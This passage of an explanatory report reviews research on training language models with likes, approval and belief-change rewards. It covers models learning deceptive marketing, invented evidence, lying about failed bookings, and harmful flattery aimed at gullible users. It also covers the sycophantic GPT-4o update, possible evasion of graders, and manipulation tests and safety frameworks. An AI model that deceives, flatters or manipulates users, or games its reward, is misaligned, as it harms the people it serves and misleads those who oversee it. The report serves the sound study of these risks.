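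The formula also fits the smaller gain for commercial models. Halving the spread halves the gain, however good the reward model is. If the spread were 2 points and the chatbot made only one choice, the 2.32-point gain for the open models would imply a correlation of about 0.7. But the chatbot chose a reply at every turn, so several smaller gains could have added up to the same total.

The correlation for likes is unknown. The formula requires the correlation between average likes and average persuasive effect among drafts written by one model for the same purpose. The figures of 0.26 and 0.31 from the donation experiments instead describe individual readers' responses to posts by many writers.

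A weak effect would also be very hard to detect. Under the assumptions of the clean test described earlier, an experimenter would need nearly 60,000 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point gain. A small study that found no benefit from engagement training would therefore not rule one out.

### Persuasion without engagement training

Leading models can already persuade people very effectively when they are told how to argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several groups of people, without giving the models any extra training. Developers don't publish everything they train on, so engagement data may have contributed, but none of these models is known to be persuasive because of it.

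British participants discussed a policy issue by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, apart from a group of ordinary online workers, who could earn smaller bonuses. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them beforehand. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a conversation about something unrelated:

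| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement over their earlier results was not statistically significant.

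Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

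Conversations with the limited AI averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted version. Conversation length is one of the main things Chai's reward model learned to increase. By that measure, the two versions were almost equally engaging, although one was much more persuasive.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that chatbots were more persuasive than human advocates. Chatbots that argued in favor of immigration moved opinions by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for short videos of people doing the same. But participants could reply to the chatbots, which wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while the videos lasted no more than a minute. The difference may have come from the format rather than from better arguments.

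In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions, although these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

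These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

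## Deception and flattery as side effects

People may approve of a reply because it helped them, agreed with them, or hid bad news. A model trained on approval can learn to do any of these, so its honesty can change even when its persuasiveness barely changes.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

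GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, voters or readers, each with a short biography. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model being trained wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or article. Each audience member wrote down their thoughts on both versions and chose one.

El and Zou compared two ways of training on these reactions. The first fine-tunes the model on the version that most of the audience chose. The second does the same but also trains the model to predict what all 20 audience members wrote. The table shows how often the simulated audience preferred each trained model's messages, where 50% is a tie:

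| Task and model | Trained on choices, vs. untrained | Trained on choices and thoughts, vs. untrained | With thoughts vs. without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 49.9% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.5% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 53.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% |

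The last column shows how much the written reactions helped, because both methods use the audience's choices and differ only in whether they use the reactions. The average win rate was 51%, so the written reactions added about one win in every hundred contests. With a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the average was 51.6%.

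Even this small gain may not come from learning about the audience. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reactions, so predicting them could have taught the two smaller models its general style, which the audience might favor. When El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini itself for the first audience, adding the written reactions made it slightly worse: it won 48.1% of contests in sales and 47.6% on social media. These results fit that explanation, but two are too few to confirm it.

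### How much dishonesty increased

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair come from different models. For example, the 4.9% vote gain is from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation is from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run.

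The increases in dishonesty are also relative to low starting rates. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems, and each cell below gives the percentage it flagged before training, after training on choices, and after training on choices and thoughts:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9 / 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7 / 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 / 24.5 / 25.0 |
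| "Disinformation" in speeches | 5.7 / 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 / 6.4 / 6.4 |
| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.7 / 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 / 6.6 / 5.5 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 / 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 1.4 |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about three more deceptive pitches among Llama's 1,024 test pitches. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 of them, so its counts varied by more than that increase.

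The change is much clearer in Qwen's posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. But Llama's rate fell, and the two models ended up with similar rates, 4.8% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama. The same audience may have drawn both toward a similar style, which for Llama meant inventing fewer numbers.

"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. In one case, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The check would also flag a correct figure the model added from general knowledge, and it would miss a false statement without numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which are not false claims.

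Results also depended on the audience. With the second audience, populist language and misleading pitches still rose on average, but disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

El and Zou did not train a copy of the model on a randomly chosen version from each pair, so some of the changes could come from retraining a model on its own writing rather than from the audience's choices. Xing and colleagues found that even retraining on ordinary web text made Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests riskier.

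### The check with real people

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained on choices and thoughts. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), people picked the trained model's description as more likely to make them buy. This is close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers.

The published significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging 49 products. The result is probably real, because it would remain significant at the usual 5% level unless the choices carried only as much information as about 250 independent ones.

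The test covered only one model and one task, and nobody bought anything. Participants saw only the two descriptions, so they couldn't tell if a feature was invented. The result shows that training on a simulated audience can produce text that real people prefer, but not that they preferred it because it was misleading, since GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches.

### Training on a juror's beliefs

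No one appears to have published an exact replication. The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), rewarded models for changing beliefs instead of winning approval. The cases came from records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger Qwen model, the juror, to convict. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

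Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify than in an open debate. When the juror's belief started at 10%, 100 training steps increased the average shift produced by the 4-billion-parameter model from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the number of different manipulative tactics per trial rose by more than 25%.

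These effects are much larger than those in *Moloch's Bargain*, perhaps because the training was more intensive and the juror harder to convince. Training on changes of mind therefore doesn't prevent dishonesty. The effect was milder in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of real people, where choosing replies for their predicted effect on opinions made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

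Some of the claims that the prosecutor models invented were not deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether these claims were true, the models accepted more of them as real evidence after training than before. They also made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it.

Models can also deceive without any special training to win people over. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI models that ran competing vending machine businesses in a simulation. It classified 12.6% of the emails as deceptive, manipulative, threatening or collusive, although the instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited such behavior. To tell whether training made a model more dishonest, researchers therefore need to compare it with the same model before training.

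### Learning whom to manipulate

A model that has information about its users can reserve flattery and deception for those who respond well to them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to the users, and the researchers trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

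In a therapy setting, users described urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage those urges. In another setting, the booking tool always failed but users could not see the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the risks when users were considering something harmful. The model had behaved almost entirely safely before training, but these behaviors appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior.

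At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into two groups. Most users had backgrounds that described them as independent and rewarded good advice. A minority had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. It could still target the minority when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

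An example with invented numbers shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose that 80% of independent users approve of good advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while the figures for gullible users are 20% and 90%. With 98 independent users and 2 gullible ones, the expected number of thumbs-up is:

| Strategy | Independent users | Gullible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
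| Encouragement for everyone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Encouragement for gullible users only | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

Targeting wins, but it raises overall approval by less than 2%. A company that watched only the total would see a slightly better chatbot.

Williams and colleagues chose the ratings that gullible users would give harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would rate it the same way. It shows what training does if such people exist and the model can recognize them. For evidence from real people, they cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right.

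### A pleased user and a well-informed one

The booking setting is the simplest example of the underlying problem. A user who has a ticket and a user who falsely believes they have one may both press thumbs-up, because the second user won't discover the mistake until they reach the airport. The two ratings look the same, as do likes for a truthful charity appeal and an invented one.

Wei and colleagues found the same problem with changes of belief. They measured how strongly each of 42 persuasion tactics was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the strength of the case. Misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change their mind and inventing evidence had some of the strongest associations, but so did appeals to logic. Training rewarded honest and dishonest tactics alike, so it could strengthen whichever the model used first.

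Training can then turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this mathematically for RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. It defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. With the drift penalty described earlier, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of a type of answer as follows:

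new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

The reward gap is how much higher the reward model scores that type of answer than the alternative, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 10% of the time and β is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.1 in favor of endorsing it raises the rate to 23%, and a gap of 0.2 raises it to 45%. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the gap.

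If users prefer corrections, training on their approval makes the model more honest. Whether this training leads to flattery therefore depends on what people reward, which can vary by user and subject.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released product is the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattering users. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

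The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company published no experiment separating the effects of these changes, so the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy but have not been shown to be the only cause.

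OpenAI also missed the problem in its tests before the release, none of which measured sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data. When a developer uses approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, a flaw that users like can pass both stages. Singh and colleagues' contest had a similar weakness, because the contestant and the judge had learned from the same likes.

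In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behavioral problems even when user tests looked good.

### Do real users reward flattery?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. When Claude risked distorting beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and rarely by making things up.

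In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not fit their values, often because those users had expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and users cannot mark down a reply for a falsehood they still believe.

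The study can't show that users preferred these replies to better ones, because nobody rated an alternative. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

A reward model trained on more than raw approval did not strongly favor risky replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best answer. This selection did not reduce the rate of risky replies, and raised it little if at all.

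An experiment with 1,500 people gives stronger evidence that users do not always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked participants to make choices about investments, donations and other matters, with or without advice from a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

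Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. The standard chatbot's advice, though slanted, brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer, probably because it still gave them useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than they would have been without advice.

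The two studies may differ because they cover different situations. Someone choosing an investment wants a good result and may find praise distracting, while someone in a painful dispute with a partner may badly want to hear that they are right. A model instructed to flatter may also flatter more obviously than one that has learned from ratings which kinds of flattery people enjoy.

### Is careless reward design to blame?

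One response is that the developers rewarded the wrong thing, and that approval data is safe as long as the reward also covers honesty. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since an older reward had kept sycophancy down until the new ones weakened that reward's influence.

Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of manipulative tactic that a prosecutor model used in a trial. The juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, so the model could gain at most 0.9 from persuasion, and a tactic was worth using only if it raised that probability by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty cut the number of manipulative tactics by more than half. But the 4-billion-parameter model's effect on the juror rose by only about 27%, compared with roughly 75% when training rewarded only the juror's belief.

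Wei and colleagues improved this trade-off by first fine-tuning the models on 614 conversations in which GPT-5.4-mini argued without manipulative tactics, and then training them with the penalty. The 8-billion-parameter model's effect on the juror rose by 48.5%, while its use of manipulative tactics fell by 60.5%.

Other safeguards worked less well. Listing the prohibited tactics in the instructions helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued without a penalty. The model's written reasoning showed that it could identify these tactics, but it still used them in its arguments. Models trained to recognize invented evidence became almost perfect at recognizing it, but their arguments did not become more honest.

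The penalty reduced pressure and threats more than false claims, possibly because a model was penalized only once per trial for inventing evidence, however often it did so. The same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to avoid detection by that model.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Adding general safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

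Some companies try to make the approval signal harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* relied on a single reaction, the "Love" button, and one of its chatbots learned to say goodbye too often. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* proposes predicting several user behaviors over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalize the model for it.

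Another option is to stop training earlier. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that one version of a character chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal data. Use of the chatbot per active user then fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Stopping early prevents a model from exploiting the reward model's errors, but it does not prevent flattery that users actually enjoy.

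OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which should help when people discover that a chatbot misled them. It will help less with the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data, because most users never recognized them. A developer can check a chatbot's claim about a booking against the airline's records and penalize a lie, but no such record shows whether someone's partner is "toxic", and the developer may have only the user's side of the story.

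## Testing models for manipulation

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after tests that did not measure sycophancy. Other developers that train on people's reactions could make a similar mistake, because most tests for manipulation measure only part of it. Some measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity), and others measure how much its messages change people's beliefs or actions (efficacy). Akbulut and colleagues measured both in Google's Gemini 3 Pro and found that propensity did not reliably predict efficacy.

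### What different tests can detect

| Test | What it could detect in a model trained on reactions | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| People read an argument and rate their agreement before and after | More convincing writing | Flattery or pressure that builds up over a conversation |
| A judge model compares messages | A change in style | Mistakes that the judge and the model share |
| The model tries to persuade simulated users | Lies, and worse treatment of gullible users | How real people would respond |
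| Single prompts check for manipulative design | Flattery, and attempts to keep users chatting | Whether these habits influence anyone |
| People talk to the model and then make choices | Changes in belief and action | Harm to a small minority of users |

In the best-known test of written arguments, Anthropic's from 2024, people rated how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) summarizes the result as Claude 3 being roughly as persuasive as human writers. Running this test before and after training a model on likes would show whether its arguments had become more convincing.

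OpenAI's test with ChangeMyView arguments is less direct, because contractors rated the quality of each argument rather than reporting whether it had changed their minds. Caffier and colleagues found that such ratings are only loosely related to what people do next.

Contests between models are inexpensive to run, but the choice of judge can determine which model wins. In PersuasionArena, the judge was trained on the same likes as the model it favored.

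Simulated users let researchers run experiments that would be unethical with real people. Akbulut and colleagues varied how much their simulated users knew and how readily they resisted suggestions. Testing with varied users is important for models trained on approval, because the chatbot Williams and colleagues trained learned to give harmful advice mainly to the few users who rewarded it.

Simulations can exaggerate how often a model manipulates. When Gemini was told to use manipulative techniques, it used them in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real people. When it was given only a goal, it used them in 22.3% of replies to simulated users and 8.8% of replies to real people. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, because the researchers could make them more aggressive when no real person was involved.

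DarkBench, one of the benchmarks that Akbulut and colleagues review, sends a model single prompts and checks the replies for manipulative design. It looks for sycophancy, attempts to keep the user coming back, and "sneaking", or slipping in changes the user did not ask for. Training on approval or on continued chatting could encourage these habits, so DarkBench might detect a problem that a test of political arguments would not. Because it uses single prompts, it can't detect habits that appear only late in a conversation.

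Another benchmark, PersuSafety, tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. A model could pass by refusing to write a scam and still flatter people who ask it for advice.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. The UK, the US and India each had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to read cards that argued for one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for police use of live facial recognition.

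In half of these conversations, Gemini had explicit instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other half, it had non-explicit instructions to pursue the goal without deceiving people or making things up.

In the finance experiments, people divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping aid that can leave people groggy and a slower one with fewer side effects. The researchers invented all the funds and supplements.

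Participants then had two chances to act. In one, which required no money, they could sign a petition or ask to consult an adviser. In the other, they could donate real bonus money to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds or exchange it for a trial of the supplement.

People who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale. Everyone else counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Each cell below gives the percentage among people who read the cards, then among those who talked to Gemini under non-explicit instructions, then under explicit ones:

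| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Strengthened their view | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Committed bonus money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. Under non-explicit instructions, the share of people who changed sides was 27 percentage points higher with Gemini than with the cards, compared with 14 points higher in public policy. In health, Gemini was no better than the cards at changing people's minds and worse at strengthening their views.

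The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which the researchers think may result from its safety training. Part of the difference between topics may therefore come from the design of the experiments.

Actions changed much less than beliefs. Talking to Gemini about finance made people much more likely to switch funds but had no clear effect on whether they asked for an adviser. It also made them more willing to invest their bonus, though some may just have felt more confident after talking the decision through. Talking to Gemini about health had no clear effect on either action.

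Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, participants in India were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their views. A test of beliefs in one country could therefore be a poor guide to actions in another.

These outcomes measure persuasion of every kind, so someone who changed sides after hearing a sound argument counts the same as someone who changed sides out of fear.

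### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

The researchers used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one technique in 8.8% of Gemini's replies under non-explicit instructions and 30.3% under explicit ones. But none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of instructions.

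One reason may be that the techniques had opposite effects. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions around them, such as the news media. Suppose blaming other groups raises the chance of such a move by 4 percentage points and appealing to fear lowers it by 4. A model that used both in every conversation would have the highest possible propensity to manipulate but would be no more persuasive than one that used neither.

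But these associations may not be causal. Gemini may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting, which would make those techniques look less effective than they are. The researchers also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

The techniques may also have added little to the replies' persuasiveness. Even when Gemini was explicitly told to use them, about 70% of its replies contained none, and it could use the same facts and arguments in both conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions to use facts and evidence were the most effective at changing opinions.

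Explicit instructions helped in some cases. In health, 55% of people changed sides under explicit instructions, compared with 41% under non-explicit ones. The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in public policy, so it is unclear whether the techniques caused the difference in health. Participants also rated the explicitly instructed model as more knowledgeable about health, so it may instead have been better at conversation.

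Measured propensity also depends on which techniques the evaluator counts. Flattery was not among the eight, so this test could have missed the most obvious fault in the GPT-4o update. Asking users would not have revealed much either, since in public policy, participants rated Gemini's helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5 under non-explicit instructions and 4.24 under explicit ones.

### Hidden aims in money and personal decisions

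*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 233 people. Participants considered hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones.

People rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. One tried to help them. Another had a hidden aim of steering them toward a harmful option, and the last had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which people switched:

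| Switch | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial choices, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden aim. The effect of the hidden aim is large in both sets of figures, at 26.5 points in the abstract and 33 in the other set.

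Adding the tactics to the hidden aim produced no measurable gain, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. Each group had about 39 people making three decisions each, so the difference between the two manipulative assistants has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. In the financial scenarios, the tactics also made people more suspicious. About 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% when the assistant had only the hidden aim.

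Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86% found the assistant with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87% for the assistant that tried to help. A developer who relied on approval ratings would hardly have noticed the difference between the two assistants.

The assistant with tactics mostly used pleasant ones. It tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and used guilt in 5%. A model trained on approval might develop the same pattern, and a checklist focused on fear, guilt and pressure would then miss most of its tactics.

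Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health conditions might have made them vulnerable to distress. This was ethically right, but it means the experiment can't show how the people most at risk would respond. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants may have taken less care than they would with their own money.

### What developers track

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The level for harmful manipulation applies to models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The definition gives no numerical threshold for belief change, and Google calls the level "exploratory". The April 2026 version added a tier for less severe risks in other areas but not for manipulation.

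Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as a way to track capabilities that people could misuse. This leaves a gap, because a company's own chatbot, if trained on reactions, could learn to manipulate its users without anyone misusing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company continued to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations.

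In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the critic thezvi found this argument unconvincing because a problem that needs a response from society may also need one from the developer. Thezvi pointed out that OpenAI's earlier framework had a "Critical" level for content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. A model that persuasive could plausibly cause severe harm.

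OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for current models, whose measured effects are usually modest and often fade. But its criteria leave out harm that builds up from many small effects, the kind that training on engagement seems most likely to cause. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o nine days after it updated the framework.

OpenAI has since addressed harmful manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The company published it in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

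Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising the older framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and another may have reached the critical level for hacking. Neither event involved persuasion, so they give little reason to expect OpenAI to add persuasion back to the tracked risks.

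The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought the capability was too poorly understood to make firm commitments about it.

### Fine-tuned versions

Developers often train a model on reactions after its main safety tests, so it matters what leads them to test it again. After each later round of training, Google checks whether the model has gained important new capabilities. It considers the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may add lighter versions of its safety tests.

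Fine-tuning a model on likes could make it more manipulative without making it appear more capable. It doesn't change the model's size and may not raise its benchmark scores. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, training on popular tweets lowered those scores.

OpenAI states that fine-tuned versions of a model below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The exception for significant increases makes the policy less lax than his criticism suggests. But the exception applies only if someone already suspects an increase, and the framework no longer tracks persuasion.

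### European rules and small models

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort people's behavior. This could matter for a model that learned such techniques from training on likes without anyone intending it.

Proving a violation could be difficult. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes and treated the results as a sign of larger risks. They also argue that evaluators should count manipulative behavior itself, because there are no real-world outcomes to measure before a model is released.

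The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation too, but its risk assessments are meant for the most powerful general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 7 × 10²³, or 7% of the threshold. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of posts and likes would add 5 × 10¹⁹, about 1/200,000 of the threshold, so the training that made the model more persuasive would not bring it under the rule.

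The results from Hackenburg and colleagues give this objection some support. Their reward model made open models 2.32 points more persuasive, while using ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. At that rate, matching the reward model's gain would take about 28 times as much computation.

However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small chatbot depended on a large commercial model and the system as a whole was not really small. The reward model had also learned from measured changes of opinion, which are much harder to collect than likes. No published experiment shows that a small model trained only on likes can match the leading models at changing people's minds.

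Compute thresholds are still useful for finding models whose persuasiveness comes from general capability. Lowering them far enough to catch every specialized model would also catch many harmless ones. It would make more sense to add a second trigger based on the type of training, such as any use of engagement, approval or opinion change as a reward. Article 5 already applies to AI systems of every size, but it prohibits harm without requiring anyone to test for it in advance.

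### Effects outside the laboratory

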